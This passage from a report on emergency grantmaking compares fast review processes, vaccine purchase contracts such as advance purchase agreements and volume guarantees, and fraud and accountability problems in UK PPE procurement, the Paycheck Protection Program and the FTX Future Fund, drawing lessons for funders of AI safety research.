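| Intensive review | 100 | 138 | 242 |
| Money for validation | 31 | 60, counting both kinds of award | 68 |
| Money for authorisation and manufacturing | 7 | Included above | 50 |
| Authorised by the FDA | – | 12 projects | 55 tests |

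The first seven large awards totaled $248.7 million, an average of about $36 million. Later awards could be much smaller. In one round, $77.7 million went to 12 tests, according to the NIH.

Applicants waited 35 days on average for a funding decision, compared with four to six months in similar federal schemes. The first panel needed about one working day and the specialists 14 days. Most of the other 20 days went on arranging the second panel's meeting and waiting for the NIH to act on each recommendation. If the second panel had met immediately and someone authorized to commit the money had attended both meetings, the same review might have taken little more than two weeks.

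RADx applicants spent an average of 53 hours on the form, or about 37,000 hours for 703 applications. Fast Grants' 6,000 applicants spent at most about 3,000 hours in total. If RADx had started with a half-hour form and asked only the 138 finalists for the full one, it would have saved applicants about four-fifths of that time, provided the first panel could still have picked the same finalists.

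The programme seems to have produced useful tests quickly. One received FDA authorisation within ten weeks of the launch. By the spring of 2021, companies with RADx support were shipping more than 500,000 tests a day. The NIH credits RADx Tech with capacity for 7.8 billion tests and related products by April 2023. But about half of the increase in American testing capacity came from a scheme that RADx Tech added in 2021, which checked tests already on sale abroad so that the FDA could authorise them quickly. An emergency funder should check whether a product already exists before paying someone to develop it.

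### Does a shorter review pick different winners?

A short review almost certainly picks some different projects from a long one, but earlier evidence on ordinary peer review suggests that a second review of the same length would too. A funder therefore needs to know whether the projects that a short review picks turn out worse. The best test would be to send the same proposals through a short and a long review, fund some that only one of them chose, and compare the results years later. Neither Fast Grants nor RADx did this. Tessier and colleagues say that comparing their projects' commercial success with that of other programmes would be very informative.

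Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports a more limited comparison, in which an AI system ranked more than 200 of the organisation's past applications. This took two days and cost about $200, against roughly $3,000 for the standard process. The system was as good as generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals the organisation had funded, though it shortlisted slightly different ones. This is encouraging for a first sift, but the test measured agreement with the funder's past choices, so a system that repeated the funder's mistakes would also have scored well.

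### Grants of tens of millions

A short first form would work just as well for large grants, because most applicants will lose and a funder needs details only from the rest. Recruiting a pool of reviewers before an emergency would also help. RADx grew out of a network that the NIH already ran, and the NIH now recommends keeping such contacts "warm" between emergencies. The NIH had no trouble finding experts in 2020, when some members of the first panel worked more than 40 hours a week for weeks. A crisis that alarms fewer people may attract fewer volunteers. Applicants can also do some of the reviewing. In the MacArthur Foundation's $100 million competition, they reviewed one another before an expert panel did, according to Lever for Change's *Lessons from Our First Peer-to-Peer Review*. Because rivals have a reason to mark each other down, it is safer to treat their scores as advisory.

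The rule that one or two enthusiastic reviewers are enough does not work for a whole $30 million grant. The average Fast Grant was about $190,000, or 0.4% of the money, so the founders could afford many failures. A $30 million mistake would have used up more than half of their fund. A funder could still let one enthusiastic reviewer approve a first tranche of, say, $1 million, and require much wider agreement before paying the rest. The freedom to change plans and the one-paragraph reports would also be reasonable for the first tranche, but not for the other $29 million.

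The reliance on universities is the hardest feature to copy. New organisations, including many AI safety groups, may have no ethics board, no experienced finance staff and nobody who has checked their founders' records. Their funder has to do those checks itself or find an established host that will. Either can take longer than reading the proposal, so a funder that expects to support such groups should arrange a host before the emergency.

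## Contracts that pay before success is known

A quick review can show that a team is competent, but not that its project will work. If a funder pays before anyone knows whether the project will work, the terms of the contract determine who loses money if it fails. Buyers of COVID-19 vaccines tried most of the possible terms.

### Who loses what

Suppose a manufacturer must spend $100 million on a factory now to deliver a vaccine as soon as regulators approve it, but nobody knows whether they will.

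Push funding goes towards the manufacturer's costs as they arise, whether or not the vaccine succeeds. Pull funding is a promise to pay only for a successful result, such as each approved dose. An advance purchase agreement is a contract to buy a stated quantity of a product before regulators have approved it or anyone has made it. It often mixes push and pull, because the buyer pays a deposit at once and the rest on delivery. A volume guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if a manufacturer sells less than an agreed amount. Funders usually offer one for a product that already works, in return for a lower price.

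| Contract | If the vaccine fails | If it works but few people want it |
|---|---|---|
| Push funding for the whole factory | The funder loses $100m | The funder has paid for an idle factory |
| Pull funding for a fixed number of doses | The manufacturer loses $100m | The funder must buy doses it does not need |
| Advance purchase agreement with a $40m non-refundable deposit | The funder loses $40m and the manufacturer $60m | The funder owes the rest of the price |
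| Volume guarantee | The manufacturer loses $100m | The funder pays for the unsold doses |

Under pull funding, the funder pays nothing if the product fails, so the manufacturer carries the whole risk and will want a higher price in return.

### Why pull funding can cost more

*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two companies. Each can build a factory for $4 per dose of capacity, or $400 million for 100 million doses. The first company's vaccine has a 20% chance of success and the second's has 5%. To break even on average, the first company needs a price of $20 a dose (20% of $20 is $4) and the second needs $80.

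If the buyer knows these chances, it can offer each company its own price, and pull funding then costs no more on average than push funding. But a company usually knows more about its prospects than the buyer does, and one with good prospects has a reason to hide them. A buyer that has to offer every company the same price must offer $80 to get both factories.

| | Likelier winner (20%) | Long shot (5%) | Expected total |
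|---|---|---|---|
| Push funding | $400m | $400m | $800m |
| Pull funding at separate prices | $400m | $400m | $800m |
| Pull funding at $80 for both | $1,600m | $400m | $2,000m |

With a single price, the buyer expects to pay two and a half times as much for the same two factories, and all the extra money goes to the candidate more likely to succeed. This argument applies only if the buyer also wants the long shot's factory, since a buyer content with one factory could offer $20 and lose nothing.

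Push funding has its own problems. A company that gets all its costs back has little reason to keep them down, and one with a hopeless vaccine may gladly take the money. Ahuja and colleagues therefore suggested that governments pay about 85% of the cost of capacity and leave companies to risk the other 15%. Companies would earn it back through a bonus on the first courses they delivered after approval. (A course is the number of doses that one person needs.)

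They estimated that capacity for the whole world would cost about $280 billion, of which governments would pay 85%, or $238 billion, in advance. To persuade even the weakest candidate, with a 13% chance of success, to risk the rest, governments would have to pay about $69 per course delivered in the first three months. That adds $112 billion on average, for a total of $350 billion. In a second version, with less push and more pull funding, the total rises to $418 billion. (The paper gives the push share as 60%, but its figures fit 70%.) The 85% is a rule of thumb, and governments would still overpay likely winners through the bonus, though by much less than with pull funding alone.

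The bonus also has to be modest. Each month of the pandemic did so much harm that a bonus equal to the full value of speed would be enormous. And companies can't control when a trial ends, because that depends on how many volunteers catch the disease. They have more control over when a factory opens, which is another reason to pay for the factory directly.

Slower research problems need a different contract. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a total quantity from whichever companies produce a good enough vaccine, instead of a fixed amount from one company. Donors used one to supply pneumococcal vaccine to poorer countries. For a disease such as malaria, a funder may not know what the research should cost or which laboratory deserves the money. With an advance market commitment, the funder can leave those judgements to companies, and only those that think they are likely to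 succeed will invest.

In a pandemic, the buyer knows what needs to be built and wants even companies that are unlikely to succeed to build it. An advance market commitment is also easy to outbid when doses are scarce, because a rich country can offer the successful company slightly more and take the supply.

### Paying for several failures

In the model that Ahuja and colleagues used in August 2020, a vaccine succeeds only if four things go right:

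- some vaccine against the virus is possible (a 90% chance);
- the general technology works (80% for established types, 60% for mRNA and 40% for DNA);
- the particular version of that technology works (80%);
- the individual vaccine works and its maker can produce it at scale (50% in final trials, and as little as 14% before human trials).

An established type of vaccine in final trials therefore had a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 29%, chance of success. No candidate had a better chance, so a buyer that chose only one should have expected it to fail.

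Similar vaccines also tend to fail together. Two inactivated-virus vaccines in final trials had a 43% chance of producing at least one success. Pairing one of them with a vaccine that used a harmless virus as a carrier raised the chance to 48%, because a flaw in one technology would not affect the other. The best three candidates had a 58% chance, the best ten 82% and the best thirty 89%. Adding candidates could never raise the chance above 90%, since all of them depended on a vaccine being possible.

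On average, less than a quarter of the capacity in the model's best worldwide portfolio would produce a working vaccine, because so many candidates would fail. Even so, the expected benefit was $137 per person for a cost of $37. British ministers accepted similar reasoning when they approved the Vaccine Taskforce's programme as a whole. A portfolio can also make sense for a buyer with less money, because half the budget still produced benefits of $109 per person.

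Governments bought much less capacity than the model recommended:

| | Recommended | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| US capacity, courses a year | 1.05 billion | 0.45 billion |
| 70% of Americans vaccinated by | March 2021 | July 2021 |
| World capacity, courses a year | 7.12 billion | 3.75 billion |
| 70% of the world vaccinated by | October 2021 | June 2022 |

The dates are projections from January 2021. Ahuja and colleagues valued the lost time at $167 billion for the United States and $1.14 trillion for the world.

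Operation Warp Speed committed $18 billion to six candidates in 2020. The model implied funding 27 candidates with more than three times as much money, according to *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022). The figure of 27 assumes that yearly capacity costs $10 a course. At $20, the price used in the table above, the best American portfolio has 18 candidates and costs about $73 billion. The United States spent too little by either calculation, but the right number of candidates depends heavily on a price that nobody knew. Both American capacity figures include AstraZeneca's vaccine, which American regulators had not authorised by the end of 2021.

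Ahuja and colleagues list several weaknesses in their analysis. More vaccines succeeded than they had expected, and they say this may have been luck, or they may have set the chances of success too low or misjudged how closely the results were linked. By early 2021 only one heavily funded vaccine had definitely failed, an Australian one that caused false positive HIV tests. If the model assumes better chances of success, rich countries buy about a quarter less capacity. But the model also understated the benefits, because it assumed too optimistically that treatments and other measures would remove half the pandemic's harm before vaccines arrived.

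The most serious doubt is about supply, because many industry experts thought manufacturers could expand only so far in the time available, whatever anyone paid. If they were right, extra orders would mostly have raised prices. In the model, supply meets demand at a price of about $10 to $40 a course, depending on how easily manufacturers can expand, and the net benefit to the world is about twice as large when expansion is easiest as when it is hardest. All these doubts weaken the case for a particular amount of money more than they weaken the case for a diverse portfolio.

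### What the American contracts paid for

The US government's contracts with Moderna, a young company that had never sold a product, show how a buyer can combine push and pull. The first large contract, for $430 million in April 2020, allowed the government to stop paying at set points. In August the government agreed to pay $12.25 a dose for 100 million doses, plus $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021, which they did on 18 December. The bonus of up to $300 million may have changed little, since Moderna already had strong reasons to hurry.

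Stopping early saved money on another candidate. The government gave Merck, a large drug company, and IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer, $38 million for a vaccine project that ended after a disappointing first trial. The government had also promised Sanofi and GSK about $2 billion for a vaccine that American regulators had not authorised by the end of 2021, but its contracts limited what it owed when a vaccine failed.

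Pfizer accepted only pull funding from the United States, which paid $19.50 a dose on delivery. By the end of February 2021, Pfizer had supplied 48 million doses and Moderna 55 million, so the lack of push funding did not obviously slow Pfizer down. But Pfizer could afford to refit its own factories, and its German partner, BioNTech, had received €475 million from European public funders. The United States also gave up some oversight, because the contract did not let an official observe production in Pfizer's plants.

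Paying for capacity does not guarantee usable doses. The government hired Emergent BioSolutions to make two of the vaccines, but in March 2021 poor manufacturing practices forced a plant it ran to close for four months. Bown reports that about 300 million doses had to be thrown away because they were contaminated or had expired. A funder that pays for a factory also needs someone to inspect how it operates.

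### The Gates Foundation and the Serum Institute

The Serum Institute of India, a private company, makes more doses of vaccine than any other manufacturer. In August 2020 the Gates Foundation provided Gavi with $150 million of at-risk funding to reserve some of Serum's output for poorer countries (Gavi, 2020). The money was meant partly to help Serum expand production before any vaccine was approved and partly to buy doses later. Serum was to supply up to 100 million doses in 2021, at no more than $3 each, to as many as 92 countries through COVAX, an international scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines that Gavi helped to lead.

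In September the foundation provided another $150 million, and the total rose to 200 million doses at the same maximum price, according to Gavi (2020). The foundation's $300 million was therefore half of the doses' maximum cost of $600 million.

If the vaccines failed, the foundation would lose whatever Serum had already spent. Several terms made this risk more reasonable. The deal covered two vaccines, AstraZeneca's and Novavax's, so one failure would not waste all the capacity. The price ceiling protected Gavi if doses became scarce. Gavi also had an option to order more doses, potentially several times the 200 million, without committing to them in advance.

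The scientific bet succeeded. According to Fortune (2021), the WHO approved Serum's version of the AstraZeneca vaccine for emergency use on 16 February 2021 and expected the company to supply COVAX with 240 million doses by the end of June.

Then a severe wave of infections struck India, and the government halted vaccine exports. COVAX had received 28 million doses by 25 March, when Gavi (2021) warned countries of delays. It had expected another 40 million in March and up to 50 million in April. By 10 May it was 150 million doses behind schedule (Jerving, 2021, *India crisis puts COVAX 150 million doses behind schedule*). Exports resumed only on 26 November. John Nkengasong, then head of Africa CDC, called the months without supply a "vaccine famine" (Jerving, 2021, *Serum Institute of India resumes COVAX shipments of COVID-19 vaccines*).

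By then Serum had made 1.25 billion doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine (Serum Institute of India, 2021), so a lack of capacity did not cause the shortage. Many of those doses protected people in India, which the agreement covered, and the foundation's money was hardly wasted. But health workers elsewhere did not get the early doses the deal was supposed to secure. Gavi's *COVAX Data Brief* (2022) counts 292 million Serum-made AstraZeneca doses shipped by November 2022. That is more than the original 200 million, but it includes later supplies, and most of it came too late to help in the spring of 2021.

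The foundation had spread the scientific risk across two vaccines, but both were to be made in the same country, which left it exposed to that government's decisions. It could have reduced this political risk by paying a manufacturer in another country for some of the doses, probably at a higher price. A better contract could not have removed the risk, because a company can't promise what its government will allow.

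That extra cost may be worth paying. Bown, Snyder and Staiger (2022), in *Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience and International Cooperation*, model an American programme that depends on foreign ingredients and faces a 50% chance that the foreign government blocks exports. Its net benefits are 60% lower than with domestic ingredients, and the export risk accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. The 50% is an assumption, and the model does not describe COVAX, but the loss is large enough that a much smaller risk would still matter.

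### Gavi's promise to buy an Ebola vaccine

After the West African epidemic, the main risk for an Ebola vaccine was commercial. A trial in Guinea had already suggested that Merck's vaccine worked, but Merck could expect few sales because outbreaks were rare and mostly affected poor rural areas.

In 2014 Gavi pledged a pull payment of $300 million to buy Ebola vaccines, according to Medical Xpress' *Global Vaccine promises $5 million to develop Ebola vaccine* (2016). In January 2016 it gave Merck a push payment of $5 million towards development. Merck would apply for a licence by the end of 2017 and have 300,000 doses available from May 2016 for trials and emergencies, according to Gavi's *Agreement will help push vaccine towards regulatory approval* (2016). Scientific American's *Unusual Deal Ensures Ebola Vaccine Supply* reports that Gavi had never before committed to buying an unlicensed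 vaccine.

The emergency doses turned out to matter most. Health workers used the unlicensed vaccine in the outbreak in eastern Congo that ended in June 2020. They vaccinated over 300,000 people in Congo and neighbouring countries, according to Gavi (2021). European and American regulators approved the vaccine in late 2019, so Merck probably missed its application deadline. In January 2021 Gavi announced an emergency stockpile of 500,000 licensed doses.

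The agreement plausibly gave Merck a reason to keep working on the vaccine after the epidemic ended. Seth Berkley, then Gavi's chief executive, said it had made the vaccine's accelerated development possible, but that overstates its role, because Canadian government scientists had designed the vaccine and other funders had already paid for trials. Even so, the agreement was a good deal, because $5 million was a small price for the emergency doses.

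Gavi had bought protection against only one species of the virus, though, and the 2026 outbreak involved another.

### Deals that exposed the buyer

In May 2021 Gavi agreed to buy 350 million doses from Novavax for COVAX, with deliveries from the third quarter of that year (Gavi 2021). Gavi paid Novavax $700 million in advance. The vaccine worked, but it didn't get its first emergency authorisations until that November. A year later, COVAX had shipped only one million doses.

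Novavax ended the agreement in November 2022, saying that Gavi had not bought the doses it had promised to and that the advance payments were non-refundable. Gavi replied that Novavax had failed to make the doses (Pharma Manufacturing, *Novavax, Gavi reach settlement in messy COVID vax dispute*). Gavi sought a refund of the money it had not already used for firm orders and began arbitration in early 2023 (MedCity News, 2024). The two sides settled in February 2024, before the hearing.

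Under the terms in Gavi (2024), Novavax paid Gavi $75 million at once and agreed to pay $80 million a year until the end of 2028, in cash or vaccines. It also offered a credit of up to $225 million towards its vaccines. These sums add up to the original $700 million, but the credit has value only if Gavi wants more of the vaccines. Without it, Gavi recovers $475 million, some of it more than seven years after signing the original contract. At the end of 2025, Novavax still owed $275 million, and Gavi had used none of the credit.

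A clearer refund clause would have helped Gavi, but a right to a refund is worth no more than the recipient can repay. BioPharma Dive describes the one-time payment Novavax might have faced in arbitration as potentially devastating for the company. A buyer is safer if it pays the advance in tranches as production proceeds, or has a bank hold part of the money until regulators approve the product.

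The European Union's COVID-19 vaccine contracts gave manufacturers only weak reasons to deliver quickly. They set a fixed price and total quantity, but the quarterly schedules were tentative. AstraZeneca had to make only "reasonable best efforts". When deliveries slipped in early 2021, the EU had little leverage.

In *Incentives for accelerating the production of Covid-19 vaccines*, Gros and Gros (2021) explain why a contract with a fixed price per dose leads to slow delivery. Expanding a factory gradually is cheaper, and the company earns the same for a dose in December as for one in January. In their model, a manufacturer that starts from nothing delivers only about 31% of a year's order in the first six months. A higher fixed price raises the company's profit but doesn't make it deliver any doses sooner. They suggest a price that falls over time, such as $20 for a dose in January and a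 dollar less each month after that.

However, making the same quantity in half the time multiplies the cost of expansion by eight in this model. A falling price also can't fix a shortage of ingredients, which manufacturers complained of throughout 2021.

Many vaccine buyers promised to cover legal claims against the manufacturer if its product injured people. If such an indemnity has no cap, a buyer that spends $300 million on doses could owe far more than that because of one rare side effect. A foundation has only its endowment to pay from and can't raise taxes as a government can, so it should insist on a cap or leave the indemnity to governments.

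**Surplus doses.** A buyer that orders several vaccines, expecting most to fail, will have too many doses if most succeed. Bown recounts that by November 2021 the United States had so much of Moderna's vaccine that it gave its place in the queue to the African Union. Donations made up 828 million of the 1.84 billion doses that COVAX had shipped by November 2022. A contract that allows the buyer to pass doses on helps, although they may arrive after the recipients needed them most.

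### Using these contracts for research grants

An ordinary research grant is push funding. The funder pays for salaries and equipment and loses the money if the research fails. That is usually right for a small non-profit organisation, which can't cover its research costs up front as Pfizer did.

The advice to cover only 85% of the cost does not suit non-profits well. A company's willingness to risk the other 15% is a sign of confidence, because it hopes to make a profit. A non-profit has no profit to gain and has to raise the 15% from another donor, which takes up the time that the emergency grant was supposed to save. The funder should normally pay the full cost of an urgent project, but in tranches, and use the first one to see whether the team can do what it said.

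A contract that pays before success is known can still reward speed by tying part of the grant to something the organisation controls, such as hiring three researchers or opening a laboratory. A bonus for early findings is riskier, because it gives researchers a reason to announce results before they have checked them.

An advance purchase agreement resembles a promise to fund the next stage if the current one succeeds. For example, a foundation could pay a laboratory $1 million to pilot a test for a new virus and promise another $8 million if the test detects at least 90% of infections in 500 samples. The laboratory could then start recruiting for the larger project before the pilot ends. An unclear target would make the promise less useful, so the two sides should agree who will supply and check the samples.

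The volume guarantee may be the most useful of these ideas for an organisation that cannot measure its results. Suppose a research group needs $10 million to expand and expects $6 million from other donors, who will take four months to decide. A foundation could give the remaining $4 million immediately and guarantee the $6 million, so that the group can hire at once. If the other donors have a 20% chance of giving nothing and otherwise give the full amount, the guarantee costs the foundation $1.2 million on average. But the foundation must keep the whole $6 million available, and the other donors may decide that the group no longer needs them. The foundation might therefore guarantee only part of the sum and ask the group to keep the guarantee confidential until the other donors have decided.

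Funders can also copy the portfolio approach by supporting several teams that use different methods, but they need to check for other dependencies the teams share. Five AI safety teams with unrelated ideas could all stop work if one company withdrew access to its models, just as one export ban applied to both of Serum's vaccines.

Like manufacturers that can't expand, a small research field may also have limited absorptive capacity, meaning it can put only so much money to good use in a given time. If only 40 people can do the work, funding ten teams instead of five may mostly raise salaries and break up good groups.

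The comparison with vaccines does not hold when the research has no measurable product. A buyer can count vaccine doses, and an independent regulator decides whether they are safe and effective, but no regulator certifies that research has made advanced AI easier to control. If a funder pays for each published paper, it will probably get more papers. If it pays for a high score on a test, researchers may find ways to raise the score that have little to do with safety.

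The case for paying for capacity is also weaker in AI safety research, because a fully staffed research group may discover nothing, while a factory that passes inspection can produce a known number of doses. Vaccine buyers have decades of data on how often candidates succeed at each stage of trials, but no one has comparable data for AI safety projects. A funder that calculated its ideal number of AI safety teams would therefore be relying on guessed probabilities.

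Pull funding is still reasonable for the parts of a project that others can check, such as working software or a dataset that other laboratories can use. For the rest, the funder has to pay in advance and ask experts in the field to judge the work before each new tranche.

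## Keeping account after the money has gone

A funder that pays in tranches can stop a failing grant, but it still has to show others why it made the grant and try to recover any missing or misspent money. Between 2020 and 2022, the British government, the American government and a private fund each spent large sums quickly, and all three ran into trouble afterwards for different reasons.

### The British priority lane

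In March 2020 British hospitals were short of masks, gowns and other protective equipment. The government appealed for help, and more than 15,000 suppliers made offers, far more than its buying team could handle. Ministers, MPs and senior officials also passed on offers they had received directly, and many kept asking what had happened to those offers. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) describes how Emily Lawson, a senior NHS official, decided to send the most promising of these referrals to a separate mailbox. This became the High Priority Lane, which ran until May.

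Each supplier in the lane had a caseworker, who tried to make contact within 24 hours, applied easier criteria at the first sift and helped the supplier improve incomplete offers. The offers then went through the same checks as everyone else's. The head start was valuable because prices changed so fast that officials generally ignored offers more than two weeks old.

| | Priority lane | Everyone else |
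|---|---|---|
| Suppliers who made offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers who won contracts | 54 (13%) | 160 (1%) |
| Contracts | 117 | 257 |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a quality problem after final checks | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

On these figures, a supplier in the lane was about 12 times as likely to win a contract as one outside it. An earlier count in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) gives a ratio of nearly 14.

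The gap doesn't prove favouritism by itself. Officials who worked in the lane said its offers were larger and more credible, and offers prioritised by a good sorting system should succeed more often. But more of the lane's contracts went to middlemen, more had quality problems, and their average prices were higher. Some of the price difference may be due to timing, because lane contracts were more likely to date from the worst weeks of the shortage. The data are incomplete, but they give no sign that referred suppliers were better. Nearly two-thirds of the referrers who gave evidence to the Inquiry had not checked the supplier they recommended.

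The lane also took up experienced buyers' time. An internal update in April 2020 warned that "VIP escalation is obstructing progress of more viable opportunities". In 2022 the High Court ruled that the lane was unlawful because it broke the requirement to treat offers equally. Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions to award contracts, but she found favourable treatment earlier in the process and recommended that no government set up such a lane again.

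One referral shows why records matter. David Meller, who owned the fashion company Meller Designs, was a friend of the Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove and had once donated to his Conservative leadership campaign. Gove's office forwarded Meller's offer to officials, who noted that Meller had "Michael Gove's ear". The company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove told the Inquiry that he had no influence over the awards. The Inquiry could trace what happened because the emails survived. But the National Audit Office found that officials had not always recorded who referred a supplier, and without that record a supplier who won fairly can't prove it.

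The lane gets more blame for wasted money than it deserves. The four governments of the United Kingdom spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. The health department spent £4.2 billion through the lane, so even if everything bought that way had been useless, it would account for less than half of the waste. Hallett puts more weight on poor planning and data, since buyers often did not know how much equipment the country had or how fast hospitals were using it.

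The department lost less to fraud, which it estimated at £256 million, about 3% of the £8.6 billion it spent on protective equipment between March and June 2020. By December 2024 it had recovered about £63 million. The government's counter-fraud commissioner thought the department might recover another £95 million from suppliers, but he agreed that it should drop claims worth £762 million because they would probably fail. Prosecutors in England and Wales told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry of only one criminal investigation, into the company PPE Medpro. The Inquiry is withholding its chapter on that company until any criminal proceedings end, according to its *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026).

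Since so little money came back, checks before payment mattered a great deal. At first, one or two people checked British companies' finances and backgrounds, and they could check about 20 companies a day. At that rate, they would have needed more than two years to check every supplier that made an offer, but about 11 days to check the 214 that won contracts. Officials sensibly left most checks until the final stage, but by then their colleagues were under pressure to close the deal. Each check generally took 24 to 48 hours, and from April officials had to finish those on promising offers within four hours.

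The government also awarded £1.5 billion to 71 suppliers before it had standardised these checks. By November 2020, the department said, 62 of those contracts had been delivered and three cancelled. As one would expect, most suppliers that had not gone through a standard check were real companies with real goods, so a check is worthwhile only if it takes little time and money.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

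The American government had to pay millions of small businesses instead of a few hundred suppliers. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, which opened in April 2020, banks and other lenders made loans for wages, rent and similar costs. The government guaranteed the loans in full and forgave them if the business spent the money as intended. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, ran the programme and largely relied on applicants to certify that they were eligible.

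The agency added checks as it went along. According to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office, there were eventually four steps:

- software compared each application with public and private databases;
- further analysis looked for odd patterns;
- staff read the suspicious files;
- the agency referred likely fraud to its inspector general, an independent official who investigates it from within.

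The full process was in place only after the programme had approved over $525 billion of an eventual $800 billion.

Nobody knows how much of the money went to fraudsters. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Fraud Landscape* (2023) estimated more than $200 billion of potential fraud across the Paycheck Protection Program and a second programme, which offered disaster loans and grants. That is about 17% of the money, spread over 4.5 million of 22.1 million payments. CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans* put the Paycheck Protection Program's share at $64 billion, or about 8% of its loans.

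The SBA disputed this and published its own estimate of about $36 billion for the two programmes together. The inspector general had counted payments with suspicious features, while the agency counted what it considered likely fraud after its own four steps. GAO cautions that a warning sign does not prove fraud. However, the agency was assessing its own work and had an obvious interest in a low number. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Report 25-10* repeated the higher estimate in 2025.

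The second programme did much worse. Its share of the inspector general's estimate was more than $136 billion, about 35% of the $385 billion it paid out. The agency dealt with applicants itself rather than through banks, and until August 2020 it approved some applications in batches. Banks had a legal duty to identify their customers, and they may have stopped a lot of crude fraud even though they stood to lose nothing on a bad loan. The programmes differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

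Whether earlier checks would have been worth the delay depends on what the delay would have cost honest businesses. If automatic screening had held up every loan by one day and stopped a quarter of the $64 billion, it would have saved $16 billion. That would have been worthwhile unless the delay cost honest businesses more than 2% of everything they borrowed. If the SBA's lower estimate is right, and the Paycheck Protection Program's share of it was the same, the saving falls to about $3 billion and the break-even cost to about 0.4%. A day's delay could well cost more than that for a shop that needs the loan to make Friday's payroll, but it probably would not have for most borrowers.

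The harder problem was that the agency had not yet built the screening. Waiting for it would have taken months, and many businesses would have closed. The agency could have built at least the database comparison before any emergency, because governments lend to small businesses in every disaster.

Recovering the money has been slow. By mid-2023, nearly $30 billion from both programmes had been seized or returned, according to the inspector general, though some borrowers who returned loans may not have committed fraud. In 2022 Congress gave prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring cases. Poor records have hindered prosecutors. For the disaster loans, the SBA sent its inspector general almost three million referrals, but about two million were unusable because they lacked information, duplicated one another or contained errors.

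### The FTX Future Fund

The charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

The Future Fund wanted to test new ways of spending large sums quickly, including an open call for applications and regranting, in which individuals each received a budget to make grants on their own judgement. It invited an initial 21 part-time regrantors and gave them about six months to spend budgets that typically ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By 1 September the fund's staff had committed over $160 million and its regrantors over $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022).

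FTX collapsed in November, and the fund closed with it. A jury later convicted the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. According to the EA Forum page, the fund made around $100 million in grants. If that figure counts only money paid, grantees received only about half of what the fund had promised.

Grantees that had already been paid might have to return the money. When a company goes bankrupt, a court-supervised estate collects what it can for the people the company owes. In the United States, the estate can seek the return of some payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and sometimes earlier, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. This is one form of clawback, the recovery of money already paid. Charities are exposed to it because they usually give donors nothing of equal value in return.

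The largest settlement among these grantees came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that hosted many smaller projects. According to their *EV updates*, they paid the estate $26,786,503, as much as they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million, according to a Charity Commission statement reproduced in *habryka's quick takes*, leaving about $22.5 million for the American one. Some of the money came from donors other than FTX, who Effective Ventures said knew about this use and supported it.

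BERI, a smaller charity that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money and warned other recipients that they might face claims. An estate that pays lawyers by the hour has less reason to pursue someone who received $20,000. But a small grantee can't be sure it won't face a claim, and may feel obliged to hold back money it had meant to spend.

The failure was in the source of the fund's money, and none of this shows that the regrantors chose badly. The fund closed after nine months, too soon for most grants to produce results, so its experiment was inconclusive.

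The fund's staff or a large grantee could have asked FTX for audited accounts and asked who controlled its customers' deposits. A week of such questions would probably have revealed weak management but might well have missed the theft. Professional investors in FTX had more access and did not uncover the fraud.

Limiting dependence on one donor is therefore safer than relying on one's own investigation of the donor. A fund can refuse to promise money until the donor has transferred it to an independent charity. That would have prevented the broken promises, though not the clawback. A grantee can also keep a reserve, or avoid signing three-year leases that depend on one donor's money. With one very large donor, these precautions mean growing more slowly and delaying some good work.

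### What the controls cost

Most of the controls that these three programmes lacked would hardly have slowed them down. The table gives rough estimates for a foundation that makes a $10 million grant and has its forms ready.

| Control | Delay before payment | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons written down the same day | About an hour | None |
| Declared conflicts of interest | Hours, or a day if someone has to step aside | Updating the declarations |
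| Tranches | None, if the first covers the immediate work | A decision before each payment |
| Information rights | None, with a standard clause | Depends on use |
| Publication deadline | None | About an hour per grant |
| Random audits | None | Several days per audited grant |
| Review by people who did not approve the grant | None | Weeks |
| Automatic expiry of emergency powers | None | A board vote at each renewal |

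In the earlier example, each day of delay to such a grant cost $350,000 on average, so a control that takes an hour costs the project very little.

**Reasons written at the time.** In 2020, UK civil servants awarded contracts to some companies that had scored badly on background checks. There may have been good reasons, but the National Audit Office could not find them in the files. It concluded that it could not give assurance that the government had dealt adequately with the risks of buying without competition.

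Some contracts were written afterwards. The Cabinet Office signed one for £3.2 million on 21 July 2020 and made it effective from 14 March, more than four months earlier. A note written that long after the decision is much less useful, because its author knows what happened next and which parts will look bad. A note written at the time can be half a page. It should record who suggested the grant, who approved it, what they didn't have time to check and how likely they thought it was to fail.

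A conflict-of-interest declaration can miss a conflict if its questions are too narrow. In April 2020 the health department bought masks for £252.5 million from Ayanda Capital. One of the company's senior advisers had belonged to a trade department advisory board, and a trade official vouched for him. The health department's form covered only links to that department and its agencies, so Ayanda could accurately declare no conflict. Hallett concluded that the health department should have identified and managed the risk.

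A foundation should ask about the recipient's links to anyone who referred, advised on or approved the grant, wherever that person works. It should ask regrantors the same question, because it chooses them partly for their contacts. A conflict does not have to stop a grant. If a regrantor wants to fund a former colleague, another regrantor can review the proposal the same afternoon.

**Tranches.** Foundations are in a stronger position to insist on paying in stages than mask buyers were in April 2020, because few grantees have another funder waiting. Mask buyers could seldom insist on it, since sellers had other customers and could demand money in advance.

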